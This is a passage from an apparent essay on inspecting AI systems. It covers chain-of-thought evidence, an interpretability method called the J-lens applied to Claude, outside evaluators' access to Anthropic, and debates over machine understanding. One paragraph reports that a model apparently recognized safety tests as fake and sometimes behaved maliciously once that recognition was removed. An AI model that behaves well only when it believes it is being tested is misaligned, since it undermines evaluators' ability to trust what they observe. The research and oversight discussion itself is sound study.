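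A chain of thought can still be good evidence. OpenAI learned from GPT-5.2's chain of thought that the model remembered a later version of the software it was repairing. METR argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative when a problem is too hard to solve without writing down the steps.

However, a model mentioning a hint is stronger evidence than a model not mentioning it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a hint swayed an answer, and that the model reports this 25% of the time when it is true and never when it is false. If the model reports it, we can be sure the hint swayed the answer, but if it doesn't, the chance falls only to 0.375/0.875, or about 43%.

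### Words the model doesn't write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is using but hasn't put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's chance of producing that word, then or later. The researchers average this over a thousand varied texts, so the result reflects a general readiness to use the word and not a quirk of one sentence.

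Researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the model's middle layers using the J-lens. They then swapped how strongly the activations represented "spider" and "ant", leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

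The model seems to have identified the animal first and then looked up its number of legs. When the researchers swapped the answers directly, the change took effect later in the network than when they swapped the animals. This suggests that swapping the animals did not just swap answers already contained in the animal patterns, such as the number 8 in the pattern for "spider".

Another experiment shows why reading a representation isn't enough to tell whether it controls a given output. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and the J-lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever task they set. They then replaced that representation with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

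The J-lens can also help us judge how far to trust test results. In some safety tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized that it was being tested. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. Its earlier good behavior may therefore have depended on recognizing the tests.

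Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as an imperfect tool that captures only part of what they are looking for. It finds concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, but many concepts take several. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swapping number words often failed, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens represents them badly. So even when the lens shows nothing suspicious, the model may still be computing something the lens misses.

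### Who opens the doors?

The J-lens researchers could inspect Claude in operation and change whatever they liked, but they work for the company that makes it. Outsiders have checked some of the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model whose weights anybody can download. Anthropic also invited comments from experts, including the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the research. They explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they had several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the research changed partly in response to their queries, though Anthropic still carried out the research itself.

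In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed themselves to embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work with access like an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This goes well beyond METR's earlier work with the company:

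| | Test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Study of how fast AI research is speeding up | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model itself, through its programming interface, for 10 business days | Internal data over about 11 weeks, and interviews with staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
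| Publication | METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit | Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |

METR (2026) describes the terms of the Opus 5.5 test, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* gives the dates of the longer study. In that study, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

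Readers can't check most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster.

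A redaction is better than a door that stays shut, because an outsider has seen what was removed and can say publicly that something is missing. The public still has to rely on a witness, as the compilers of the Encyclopaedia Britannica relied on Dutens. METR is a better witness than Dutens was, since it isn't limited to one evening's performance. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

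The companies still choose who inspects them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

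More access may not produce agreement either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain about it. That study also examined a company's research rather than a model, and someone could read every internal document at Anthropic without learning how Claude adds.

### What would a complete explanation leave open?

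If an inspection met every condition and traced each step from question to answer, we would know what produced the behavior. We would also know more about the system's ability than we could learn from its past performances. Anyone who knew about the Turk's operator could have predicted that its play would change whenever the operator did. Similarly, the discovery that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board gives us a reason to expect legal moves in games that were not in its training data.

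Looking inside the system doesn't settle the question, because we would still have to decide whether the mechanism we find thinks. Finding a person in the Turk ended that argument because everyone already agreed that people think. There is no such agreement about neural networks, so finding a representation of the game board inside one doesn't end it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a story to argue that Othello-GPT does more than exploit superficial patterns. While you are playing Othello, something outside keeps calling out moves, and nearly all of them are legal. You look outside and find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your game, so whatever is calling must be following the board. Functionalists can accept this as a limited kind of understanding.

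Searle could accept every measurement and still deny that the system understands. The man in his Chinese room might keep a perfect diagram of a game without knowing that it was a game. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through their biological powers, as stomachs digest food, and that a program can only simulate this. Vaucanson's duck would not have digested its grain even if its wheels had modeled every chemical step of digestion. Functionalists reply that thinking may be more like adding than like digesting, since a machine that simulates the addition of 36 and 59 has added them.

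People who agree that the process matters can also disagree about which of its features count. Gurnee and colleagues borrowed a theory from neuroscience, which holds that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared "workspace" in the brain that many specialized processes can read. They found that some of Claude's representations play a similar role, since the model can report them, hold them in mind on request and reason with them. But the brain's workspace sends information back through recurrent loops, while Claude passes information through its layers in one direction as it produces each piece of text.

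People who care about the role will be impressed by the similarity, while those who think consciousness needs the loops will point to the difference. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face concludes that their work doesn't show whether it does. Better tools could describe the flow of information in Claude much more exactly, but they could not settle whether a mind needs loops.
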